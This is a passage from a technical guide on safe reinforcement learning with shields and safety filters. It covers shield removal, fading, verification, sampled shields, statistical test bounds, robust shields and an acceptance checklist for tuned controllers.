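The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not show that the tuned policy can run without its shield either, because it applies only if the same filter stays on after training. For example, the crude corridor policy can perform as well as any safe policy with a filter on, but it walks into the pit once the filter is off.

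A shielded learner also has little chance to find out which actions are dangerous. Suppose the corridor robot learns Q-values by choosing from a list of allowed actions. It never tries "right" in cell 2, so that action's Q-value stays at its starting value of 0. With a reward equal to the cell number and a discount factor of 0.9, "stay" reaches a value of 24.5 and "left" 23.6, so the robot still chooses "stay" after the engineer removes the shield. If the engineer instead subtracts one point for each cell between the robot and cell 6, every reward falls by 6 and every learned value by 60, but the best behaviour is the same. "Stay" is now worth −35.5 and "left" −36.4, while the untried "right" still has a value of 0, so the robot goes right as soon as the shield is off. In a neural network, the value of an untried action depends on how the network generalises from other actions, which is even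 harder to predict.

The policy may also reach states it never visited in training. For example, a robot that trained behind the shield has never been in cell 4, so it has not learned that "left" is its best chance there.

Training a policy on safe examples alone does not make it safe. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) trained two robot models on demonstrations of four tasks, such as hanging up a mug. The researchers set the position and velocity limits to the lowest and highest values in the demonstrations, so every demonstration stayed within them. When the trained models ran on their own, one stayed within the position limits in an average of 51% of steps and the other in 23%. They stayed within both the position and velocity limits in 48% and 20% of steps, respectively.

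### Snake agents tested with the shield off

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested whether a penalty for blocked actions could teach a policy to do without its shield. Their agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its own apples first or by making the other snake crash into it. At each crossing, the shield calculated each direction's lowest achievable probability of a collision in the near future. It blocked any direction whose probability was above a threshold, set at 1% or 50%. If every direction was above the threshold, it allowed only the safest one.

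The researchers trained four agents by deep Q-learning for 270,000 steps each. The reward was 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. Two of the agents had what the researchers call an informed shield. Whenever one of these two agents reached a crossing with blocked directions, the shield gave it a reward of −100 for each blocked direction, whether or not the agent had proposed that direction. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

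| Training | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| 1% shield | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| informed 1% shield | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| informed 50% shield | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With the shield off, the agent that had trained without one won the most games. The penalties helped, but the better of the two informed agents still won 94 fewer games than that agent. With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well and never lost through a collision. The differences with the shield off are too large to be chance variation between games, but the table contains only one trained policy per method, so another training run might have given a different gap.

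The researchers suggest that the informed agents did poorly because they were penalised for actions that might lead to a collision later, and so did not experience the collision itself. The size of the penalty may also have mattered. With the 1% shield, an agent lost 100 points whether it chose a direction with a 2% risk of collision or one with a 100% risk, so it could not learn which was worse. An unshielded agent learns the difference because it crashes far more often in the second direction.

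Results were similar for a more cautious type of agent, which received no reward for cutting off the other snake. The agent trained without a shield again had the fewest collisions when all the agents played unprotected, but it had learned by colliding, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Removing the shield can also leave a policy unable to do its task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone flew well with its filter on and badly with it off.

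### Fading the shield out

The Snake agents did not train further after the shield was switched off. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning, and compared a sudden switch-off with a gradual one. They used six grid worlds in which the agent could not fully observe its surroundings, with tasks such as crossing a maze of traps or getting past a patrolling robot.

The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, an on-policy algorithm. Two of them had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes. One then lost it at once, while the other's shield was active with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

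| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| faded out | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, the agent broke the safety rule in nearly half of the remaining episodes. All its unsafe habits took effect at once, and it had to unlearn them together. When the shield fades out, it still blocks most unsafe proposals, but one occasionally goes through and earns a large negative reward. The agent can therefore correct one habit at a time and still reach its goal in most episodes.

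The fade has to be slow if the policy still makes many unsafe proposals. Suppose a policy makes ten per episode and the shield catches each with 99% probability. At least one gets through in about 10% of episodes, or 65% if the probability falls to 90%. An engineer can track how often the policy makes unsafe proposals and lower the probability only once they are rare.

Both agents that lost their shields ended up safer than the one that never had a shield, the opposite of the Snake result. The further training probably explains much of this difference. The tasks also differed, since rewards were rare in the grid worlds. In one of them, an unshielded agent acting at random reached the goal in only about 1% of episodes. The shield helped the agents find a successful route early, and an agent that already knows such a route has less reason to explore dangerous ones.

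Fading out the shield is still unsuitable if even one violation is unacceptable, because the method teaches the agent by letting some violations happen. It also leaves the policy without a guarantee, and the faded agent still had a few violations.

Anyone removing a shield should also check whether the policy relies on it for information. In many of Carr and colleagues' experiments, the agent received a list of the states it might be in, calculated from its past observations. The agent cannot run without this list, so the system has to keep calculating it after the shield is gone. The same applies to a shield's memory, such as the water tank's valve timer, if the policy trained with it as an input.

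### A bound on the risk without the shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a training method that limits how unsafe a policy can be after the shield is removed. The method needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting states, and an estimate of how likely the system is to fail after each action if the backup then takes over. The backup takes control when the proposed action is riskier than the backup's action by more than a set margin.

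The learner's records end at that point with the proposed action and a penalty of size $\kappa$, so the learner cannot earn reward from what the backup does. This prevents it from relying on the shield to complete the task.

Suppose that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and that a run earns nothing after a failure. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the learned policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return in this penalised training problem. Then

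$$\text{risk of } \pi \text{ alone} \;\le\; \text{risk of } \pi \text{ with the shield} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa}.$$

The risk here is the probability of failure averaged over runs of different lengths, with the discount factor $\gamma$ giving longer runs less weight.

The proof uses the fact that a run is the same with and without the shield until the first intervention. Removing the shield can therefore add risk only in runs where it would have intervened. The learner loses $\kappa$ points in each such run, so if it loses at most $\delta$ points on average, the probability of an intervention is at most $\delta/\kappa$. A policy that solves the training problem perfectly never triggers the shield, so removing the shield doesn't change how it behaves.

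A second bound covers performance. Let $\pi^*$ be any policy to which the engineer wants to compare the result, and $P(\pi^*)$ the probability that it would trigger the shield, averaged over run lengths in the same way. Then

$$\text{return of } \pi^* - \text{return of } \pi \;\le\; \Bigl(\kappa + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)P(\pi^*) + \delta.$$

A larger penalty therefore tightens the bound on risk and loosens the bound on performance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. Suppose the learned policy falls 1 point short of the best. With a penalty of 1, the bound on the added risk is 100%, which any policy satisfies. A penalty of 100 reduces the bound to 1%. If $\pi^*$ would trigger the shield with a probability of 2%, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 also increases the first term of the performance bound from about 2 points to 4.

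The engineer rarely knows $\delta$, because that would require knowing the best possible return. Large penalties also make returns vary more between runs, which makes learning harder and may increase $\delta$. In Wagener and colleagues' experiments with a simulated running robot, larger penalties consistently made the policy safer when it ran without the shield but reduced its return, as the bounds suggest.

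The theory also requires that wherever the shield blocks an action, the policy has another one that the shield would accept. Otherwise, maximising return may lead the policy into states where it cannot avoid an intervention. Suppose it can earn 1 point by entering a corridor in which the shield will intervene whatever the policy does, or earn nothing by staying out. If the intervention comes 500 steps later and $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting reduces the penalty to less than 1% of its size, so the policy will enter unless the penalty is above about 152 points. An absolute shield avoids this problem because every state in its safe region has an allowed action.

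The running robot shows what can happen if this condition fails. One part of its body had to stay within a set height range. A simple shield predicted the height one step ahead and stopped the run if the predicted height was out of range. The robot broke no rules during training but was consistently unsafe without the shield. Wagener and colleagues think the simple shield rejected every available action in some states. Policies trained with a shield that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe without it.

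An engineer can also use the argument behind the risk bound to test the policy without causing accidents. The engineer runs the finished policy with an absolute shield on and measures the share of runs in which the shield intervenes at least once. Without the shield, the policy can fail in at most that share of runs, apart from sampling error. If the shield intervenes in 3 runs out of 1,000, the estimated limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, however serious the blocked actions were.

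### Alternating between the task and safety

A method from October 2026 uses the shield only as a teacher. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a network to copy an expert whose own actions were sometimes unsafe. Each round of training has two parts:

1. One ordinary update moves the network's actions closer to the expert's.
2. Several safety updates follow. For each, a safety filter finds the closest safe action to the one the network now proposes, and the update moves the network towards it.

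The usual alternative is to add a penalty for unsafe actions to the training objective, which leaves the policy slightly outside the limit. Suppose the expert drives at a speed of 3 and the safe limit is 1. The network minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-3)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a-1)^2$$

for speeds $a$ above the limit, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The best speed is $(3+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is 1.18 for a weight of 10 and 1.02 for a weight of 100. It never reaches 1, because a squared penalty has no slope at the limit while the expert's example still pulls the speed upwards.

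With alternating updates, the engineer can reduce the excess by adding safety updates to each round. If each update towards the expert closes a tenth of the gap to 3 and each safety update halves the excess over the limit of 1, the speed settles at 1.18 with one safety update per round, 1.013 with four and 1.0008 with eight. The speed gets closer to the limit but stays above it, so it makes sense to train with a limit slightly stricter than the real one.

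Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated racing car. The networks drove without a filter from 120 starting positions per training run, for up to 12 laps each. A violation meant leaving the track or turning more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

| Controller | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| expert | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| expert with filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| network that copies the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
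| network that copies the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| added penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| added penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| alternating, one safety update | 11.7% | 5.142 s |
| alternating, up to eight safety updates | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The alternating method had about a sixth as many violations as the best penalty, at almost the same lap time. It also uses a weight, which scales the safety updates. Weights of 10 and 100 worked well, but violations were common with weights of 1 or less because the safety updates were too weak to finish the corrections within the training time. The method needs more computation than ordinary imitation because the filter has to find new safe actions for each safety update.

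Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the network's actions in the states used for training become safe in the limit. The proof does not cover other states the car can reach.

The proof's conditions did not hold in the racing task. The filter corrected the network in only 6% to 7.5% of states, but because the same network chooses the actions in every state, updating it to correct those states also changed its actions elsewhere. Between 88% and 95% of the squared change from the safety updates occurred in states that needed no correction.

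The method worked mainly because it improved the training data. During training, the researchers kept adding the states the network reached while driving, each paired with the expert's action there. A safer network reached different states, where the expert's actions were safer to copy. To check this, they trained ordinary copying networks from scratch on data collected with each method. Violations occurred in 13 of 360 test runs with data from an alternating run, compared with 110 with data from a run of plain copying. Cao and Borrelli still recommend keeping a filter as a fallback.

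### Verifying the tuned network

None of these training methods proves that the finished policy is safe, but a separate check can. Under the same conditions as before, a policy that starts in the safe region is absolutely safe without its shield if and only if the most permissive shield would allow its action in every state the policy can reach. The earlier induction proves that such a policy is safe, while any action the shield would block could take the system out of the safe region.

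In the corridor, a policy that goes right in cell 1, stays in cell 2 and goes left in cell 3 passes the check, so the robot can run it without a shield. The crude policy, which always goes right, passes in cell 1 but fails in cells 2 and 3. If a policy chooses at random, every action it might take has to pass, so the engineer should switch off exploration before the check.

A neural network with continuous inputs has too many states to check one by one. Verification software instead searches for any input within given limits that produces a forbidden output, and either finds one or proves that none exists. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents to steer to a target without collisions and picked the five that performed best. The five had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the software found unsafe inputs for all of them. None of the hundreds of agents the researchers examined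 was safe for all inputs.

The researchers therefore kept the shield only where a policy might fail. Their method works as follows:

1. A program divides the input space into boxes and uses random samples to sort them into probably safe and unsafe ones.
2. The verification software checks each probably safe box and reclassifies it as unsafe if it finds a bad input.
3. Another program merges neighbouring unsafe boxes into larger ones, because checking about 60,000 small boxes at every step would take too long. A merged box may include some safe inputs, where the shield then runs unnecessarily.
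4. During operation, the system calls the shield only if the current input lies in an unsafe box.

In the corridor, the crude policy would need the shield only in cells 2 and 3. The check has to test whether an action could take the system out of the safe region. If it tested only for an accident at the next step, it would wrongly pass "right" in cell 2.

Corsi and colleagues tested the five agents from this task, called Particle World, and five from a robot navigation task:

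| Task | Steps with the shield running | Running time with full shield | Running time with partial shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29% to 45% | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times |
| robot navigation | 1% to 62% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The running times are relative to a policy with no shield. The shield contained 1,000 logical formulas, and a simpler shield would slow the system less to begin with. In the navigation task, the researchers skipped the formal check in step 2 to save time, so the policy had only a statistical assurance in the boxes without a shield.

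The method helps most when a policy is safe almost everywhere. In Particle World, the shield still ran in about a third of all steps, although it had to change at most 11% of actions. Smaller boxes might reduce unnecessary calls to the shield, but finding the current input's box would take longer.

### Training a policy that is simple enough to verify

Another way to avoid verifying a large network is to turn it into a simpler policy. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, developed a method called REVEL that does this repeatedly during training. It combines a neural network $f$ with a simple policy $g$, which divides the state space into regions and uses a linear formula in each. Verification software can handle $g$ easily and produces a set of states $\phi$ that $g$ provably never leaves. The set includes all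 starting states and no forbidden ones. The combined policy is

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if every possible next state is in } \phi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The method starts with a safe $g$ that an engineer has written by hand, then repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** Train the network $f$ to imitate $g$.
2. **Update.** Improve $f$ by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $g$ and $\phi$ protecting the system.
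3. **Project.** Find a new simple policy that imitates the improved combination as closely as possible and is provably safe, and compute a new set $\phi$ for it. To imitate more closely, the method can split a region in two and fit a separate formula in each.

The software never verifies the network. The safety of the combined policy depends only on $g$, $\phi$ and the model's worst-case predictions, so step 2 can change $f$ freely. Step 3 produces the new proof. On a set of continuous control problems, REVEL found better policies than methods with a fixed shield.

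REVEL returns the combined policy, which still has to check every action, so the network never becomes safe to run alone. But the simple policy $g$ is provably safe without a shield. An engineer who cannot run any checks during operation could use $g$ instead of the network and accept any resulting loss of performance.

Anderson and colleagues prove a bound on how far the simple policies are, on average, from the best policy of their kind. The bound weakens as the shield intervenes more often, because the network learns nothing useful from actions that $g$ chose. The proof also assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which makes the problem much easier than most real control tasks.

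### What to repeat after each further update

Any change to a network's weights can change its action in any state, so a proof about the old network does not apply to the new one. Rounding the weights to fit a smaller chip is also such a change, so the engineer should verify the exact version that will run.

How much work this involves depends on the method:

| Method | After further training of the policy | After a change to the model or safety requirement |
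|---|---|---|
| full shield | no new proof for an absolute shield | recompute the shield |
| shield only where the policy may fail | sort, verify and merge the boxes again | recompute the shield, then repeat the work on the boxes |
| REVEL, combined policy | no new proof until the next projection | find a new $g$ and $\phi$ |
| REVEL, simple policy alone | project again and prove the result safe | find a new $g$ and prove it safe |
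| policy trained to run unaided | repeat all tests, since there was no proof | retrain the policy and repeat all tests |

Verifying the boxes for the five Particle World policies took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors, so verifying a network after every training update is impractical. Computing the shield took less than three seconds, and the same shield can be reused when only the policy changes. An engineer can keep the full shield on during tuning and verify only the version meant for release.

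A policy that has learned to run without its shield can lose that ability if it is tuned again with the shield on. If the engineer does not penalise interventions during this tuning, nothing discourages unsafe proposals, and they may return. The engineer therefore has to either fade the shield out again or continue the penalties or safety updates throughout the new training.

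## Testing the tuned controller when the shield may be wrong

A shield that contains an error can let an unsafe action through, and tuning may make the policy choose that action. The risk is greatest when engineers estimate the shield from simulations or recorded data, because no proof covers cases missing from the data. They then have to rely on tests, and the results depend on which policy is in control.

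### How a missed move makes an action look safe

To shield a continuous system, a designer needs to know which boxes of the state space the system can reach from each box under each action. Calculating this exactly is often impossible, so Brorholt and colleagues estimated it by sampling:

1. Place $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of the box, which gives $n^k$ points in $k$ dimensions.
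2. From each point, simulate the action until the controller's next decision.
3. Record the box in which each simulation ends.
4. Treat the recorded boxes as reachable and all others as unreachable.

Where chance plays a part, they either sampled the random values too or used the worst one, such as the weakest possible bounce.

The error can enter at step 4. Suppose a box covers one metre of floor, with a patch of oil between 0.4 and 0.6 metres. A robot that brakes on the patch slides into a pit, but anywhere else in the box it stops safely. With two sample points, at 0.25 and 0.75 metres, neither simulation starts on the oil, so the shield allows braking throughout the box. A simulation from a third point in the middle would end in the pit and expose the error. The error also spreads to other boxes, because the shield allows actions there that lead into this box, which is wrongly marked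 safe.

On a given grid, missed moves can make a shield too permissive but never too strict. In his thesis, Brorholt computed two shields for a bouncing ball, one using 16 points per box and the other 256. They differed in 88 of 520,000 boxes, and the 256-point shield was stricter. He worried about such gaps but expected that treating all states in a box alike would make the shield cautious enough to compensate for most of them.

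The voltage converter in the 2023 experiments shows how fragile this compensation can be. On the coarsest grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that passed a test of a million runs. Sampling three or four points revealed more possible moves, and no safe strategy was left from the starting state. The two-point shield therefore existed only because the sampling had missed some moves, though it may still work. On finer grids, sampling two, three or four points each produced a shield, so the converter itself can probably be kept safe.

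*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives the same warning for agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. A shielded agent may violate its specification if the model's graph of possible moves differs from the real one.

### The test of the bouncing-ball shields

For the bouncing ball, each box covers a small range of heights and velocities, and the controller decides ten times a second whether to hit the ball. Brorholt and colleagues tested each sampled shield for up to a million runs with an agent acting at random. They also computed shields with JuliaReach, a tool that calculates a set of states guaranteed to contain every possible outcome.

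| Grid size | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no violation |
| 0.02 | 16 points per dimension | 11 min 3 s | no violation |
| 0.01 | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | no violation |
| 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | no violation |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, coarser time step | 24 h 30 min | no safe strategy from the start |
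| 0.01 | JuliaReach, finer time step | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

Sampling eight points per dimension also gave no violations at either grid size. At a grid size of 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that a safe strategy existed. At 0.01, its shield largely matched the sampled one and was slightly more cautious, but sampling with four points was about 130 times faster. The ball is also a fairly easy case for JuliaReach, because it follows linear equations between impacts.

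The researchers separately checked how well the sampling predicted single moves. They simulated 100 million random pairs of states and actions and counted how often the ball ended in a box that the model listed as reachable. With three points per dimension, the share was above 99% on all but the coarsest grids. At ten decisions a second, even an error rate below 1% could add up, but most of the missed moves probably did no harm because they ended in a box that was safe anyway.

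A random agent is a sensible first test because it is likely to challenge the shield more often than a trained one. But the same model of the ball produced both the shield and the test runs, so the test could reveal gaps between the sample points but not errors in the model's physics.

### What a clean test proves

Let $p$ be the probability that a run contains a violation. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 99% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would have only a 1% chance:

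$$(1-p)^n = 0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.01^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 100}{n} \approx \frac{4.6}{n}.$$

A million runs without a failure therefore give an upper limit of 4.6 failures per million runs, so at least 99.9995% of runs are safe. The paper reports this figure for the other models, but for the bouncing ball it reports 99.9999%, or at most one failure per million. That would take about 4.6 million runs without a failure, and a million support it with only 63% confidence. The safer figure for the ball is also 99.9995%.

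Even the correct limit can be weak for a machine that operates continuously. If each run lasts two minutes, a year contains about 263,000 runs, and the limit still allows an average of 1.2 failures a year. Lowering the limit to one failure a century would take about 120 million test runs without a failure.

The limit applies to the policy, starting states and environment used in the test. Changing any of them can change $p$.

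### Why the result does not carry over to a tuned policy

An invented example shows how much the policy matters. Suppose a shield has one flawed cell, where it allows an action that causes an accident once in 10,000 uses. A random agent reaches this cell in 1% of its runs and then picks the bad action a third of the time. Its failure rate per run is

$$0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.0001 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-7}.$$

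In a million test runs, the expected number of failures is 0.33, so the probability of seeing none is $e^{-0.33}$, or about 72%. If the bad action earns a little more reward than the others, a tuned policy may learn to go to the flawed cell in every run and take that action there. It would then fail in one run out of 10,000, even though the shield is unchanged and the policy takes only actions the shield allows. That is 300 times the random agent's failure rate and about 22 times the upper limit from the test with no failures.

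Testing the tuned policy itself would expose the flaw much sooner, with a 99% chance of at least one failure in about 46,000 runs. Tuning can also reduce the risk, since a policy may be safer than the random agent if visiting the flawed cell doesn't improve its performance.

In general, a random test gives almost no limit for other policies. Suppose the shield allows at most $m$ actions in each state and a run contains $T$ decisions. A random agent makes the same choices as a given deterministic policy with a probability of at least $m^{-T}$, so

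$$p_{\text{tuned}} \le m^{T}\, p_{\text{random}}.$$

If the shield allows two actions at each decision and the limit for the random agent is 4.6 in a million, the limit for the tuned policy exceeds 100% after 18 decisions. A two-minute run with the bouncing ball has 1,200 decisions, though the shield allows only one action at some of them.

Running the tuned policy more often is not always enough either. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard tests of learned agents are very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It recommends adversarial testing, which searches for the conditions under which an agent fails. An engineer can apply this to a shield by training a policy that is rewarded only for causing violations. If the shield gives a correct absolute guarantee, this policy will never receive a reward.

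### How much evidence there is of exploitation

No published study appears to have compared the violations of a random policy and a tuned policy under the same faulty shield. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied the shield for other reasons.

In the cart experiment of Zhang and colleagues, one filter let the cart go too fast to brake in time. With that filter, the policy scored about 32 points more than the best safe policy could. The extra reward must have come from unsafe behaviour, since the cart broke the limit in every run.

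Zhang and colleagues saw a similar result with their learned filter, which weighs safety against staying close to the proposed action. When they cut the maximum weight on safety to a quarter of its usual value, the average return rose by about 12 points and only 0.01% of runs were safe. They do not describe either result as exploitation. Both filters were also wrong by a wide margin, so the results are weak evidence about whether an optimiser would find a small, rare gap.

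Other results from the same study are evidence against this. The researchers normally let a backup policy take control in some training runs, so that the filter's data included the backup policy's actions. When they left those runs out, the share of safe runs with the cart fell to 83.9% but the return did not improve, so the violations look like errors that did not benefit the policy. New policies trained through a frozen filter were safe in 99.98% of runs with the cart and in all test runs on the Circle task, although the optimiser had plenty of time to find weaknesses in a filter that did not change.

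*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* contains two further cases. In the first, the policy that took the risky road behind a short-sighted shield benefited from a limitation of the shield's design, not from errors in its estimates. In the second, a task with two aircraft, the policy behind the learned shield earned slightly more reward than the one behind a shield with the true probabilities, and the researchers attribute this to slightly riskier behaviour. The agent's frequent visits to high-reward states had made them look safer than other states.

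Learned filters are especially weak here because their errors tend to occur in states the task policy tries to reach. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot whose safety estimate comes from data collected by a cautious policy. That policy may never grasp a bag, so the robot has little data on whether dragging the bag along a table is safe. The filter has to judge such actions once a task policy is in control. The value-based filter of Oh and colleagues, also learned, allowed some violations during training.

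The little evidence available on shields sampled on a fine grid is reassuring. In Brorholt's thesis, learned policies caused no violations behind shields built with 256 points per box. A more direct experiment would be easy to run. The two-point shield for the bouncing ball has a known flaw and takes under two minutes to compute, so someone could train policies behind it and compare their failure rate with the random agent's.

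### Shields that allow for uncertain probabilities

Designers can also design the shield to account for possible errors in its transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this for a limit on the probability of failure. Its shield uses a range for each transition probability instead of a single estimate, and assumes the worst combination of values within the ranges.

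The ranges come from counting. Suppose $K$ out of $N$ samples of an action led to a certain next state. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method in statistics, gives the following limits for the true probability:

$$\text{lower} = B^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,K,\,N-K+1\right), \qquad \text{upper} = B^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,K+1,\,N-K\right).$$

Here $B^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution, and $\tau$ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true value. The lower limit is 0 if $K=0$, and the upper limit is 1 if $K=N$. If the model has $\psi$ transitions, the probability that all the intervals contain their true values is at least $1-\psi\tau$.

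The shield then works like the one with risk allowances described earlier, except that it uses the worst probabilities in the ranges. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals, the policy's choice must satisfy

$$\sum_a x_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,q'(s') \le q.$$

As before, $x_a$ is the probability of action $a$, $q$ is the current allowance and $q'(s')$ is the allowance for the next state $s'$. Each $q'(s')$ must also be at least the risk from $s'$ under the safest policy and the worst-case probabilities.

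Suppose the designer of the earlier four-step example does not know that action B fails with probability 0.1, and B fails only five times in 100 trials. A shield that uses the observed rate of 0.05 lets the policy take B twice and occasionally a third time, so the policy can fail in about 19% of runs although the limit is 10%. The 99% interval for B's failure probability runs from 0.011 to 0.135. A robust shield uses the upper end, 0.135, and lets the policy take B once with a probability of at most 74%, which gives a true failure rate of at most 7.4%.

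More data makes the robust shield less cautious. After 100 failures in 1,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.127, and the policy can take B once with a probability of up to 79%. After 1,000 failures in 10,000 trials, the limit falls to 0.108 and the probability rises to 93%.

If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that obeys the shield meets the limit. An optimiser can therefore tune the policy to any degree within the shield without invalidating the guarantee. A test with a random agent that finds no violations does not provide this assurance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove bounds on the lost reward, which shrink as the ranges narrow.

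Samples alone still cannot show that a move is impossible. If an outcome never occurs in $N$ trials, the upper limit on its probability is small but not zero. The designer must either know the graph of possible moves or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. If the lower limits of the observed outcomes add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, any other outcome would have a probability below $p_{\min}$, so the assumption rules it out. For an action that always had the same outcome, with $\tau = 0.01$, this takes about 530 samples if $p_{\min}$ is 1% and 5.3 million if it is one in a million. The guarantee can fail if the real environment has an outcome rarer than $p_{\min}$.

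The experiments used two versions each of Pac-Man, a media-streaming task and a grid world with bombs, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The researchers compared robust shields with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. The exact-estimate shield often earned a high reward but frequently missed the safety target with small or moderate samples. The robust shields met the target but earned less reward with few samples. As the data grew, they came close to a shield that used the true probabilities. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty that the method could not produce a robust shield.

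Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, with three random seeds per setting. Fifteen episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 99% confidence, so the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof. The proof assumes that the samples come from the environment where the controller will run. If they come from a simulator, the ranges account for sampling error but not for differences between the simulator and the real machine.

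### An acceptance checklist

An engineer who has to approve a tuned controller behind an estimated shield can proceed as follows:

1. **Set the standard before testing.** Choose the highest acceptable failure rate per run. For 99% confidence, divide 4.6 by this rate to get the number of clean runs needed. If ten versions may go through the test, use 6.9 instead of 4.6, because each extra version is another chance for an unsafe one to pass by luck. *PyDSMC*, a Python toolbox for evaluating neural agents, can help with the statistics.
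2. **Check the shield without the policy.** Compute it again with more sample points and look at every box where the two versions differ. Simulate random states and actions to see how often the system makes a move that the model does not list.
3. **Test three policies behind the shield.** A random policy covers many states. A policy trained to cause violations searches for gaps. The tuned policy shows how the product will behave, so use the exact version meant for release, with exploration switched on or off as it will be in operation.
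4. **Record more than violations.** The measurements in the table below can reveal a problem before an accident happens.
5. **Trace every violation to its cause.** Under an absolute shield, a run that starts in the safe region can leave it only if something breaks the conditions of the proof. Find the first step at which the system left the region. Either the model did not list that move, or the fault lies in the sensors, the software or the execution of the action.
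6. **Repair the shield and start the test again.** Add the missing move to the model, recompute the shield and discard the earlier clean runs. A policy trained further under the new shield may find the next gap.

| Measurement | What to look for |
|---|---|
| violations | any at all under an absolute shield, or a rate above the limit under a probabilistic one |
| moves missing from the model | any such move, even a harmless one, since it shows that the list is incomplete |
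| states with no allowed action | any such state during a run that started in the safe region |
| interventions | how often they happen and in which states, compared with the controller before tuning |
| distance to the boundary | the smallest distance in each run and the share of time spent next to the edge of the safe region |
| return | a value above the best that a safe policy could achieve |

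A controller that needs more interventions depends more on the shield being right, although the cruise-control experiment showed that it isn't necessarily a worse controller. The distance to the boundary matters for the same reason. In the corridor, replacing blocked actions in cell 2 with "stay" instead of "left" raises the reward but doubles the share of time spent in cell 3, from 25% to 50%. If the model has underestimated the draught, the controller with the higher reward will reach the pit sooner.

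Later changes to the system call for different amounts of work:

| Change | New test | New shield |
|---|---|---|
| further training, a new reward or a new replacement rule | yes, with the new controller | no |
| rounding or compressing the network | yes, with the compressed version | no |
| switching exploration on or off | yes | no |
| different starting states or a different mix of tasks | yes, after checking that every start is in the safe region | no, if the model still applies |
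| different time between decisions | yes | yes, because every action now has different outcomes |
| new brakes, motors, load or sensors | yes | yes, unless the old model already allows for the change |
| a move in operation that the model does not list | yes | yes |
| a stricter safety requirement | yes | yes |

The first three rows assume that the shield does not change during training. If it does, Hashimoto and colleagues' rule of certifying each new version on separate data also applies, and the engineer should follow the earlier procedure for replacing a shield. For a proven absolute shield, the new tests in those rows check performance and the conditions of the proof, while for a sampled shield they are the main evidence that the tuned controller is safe.
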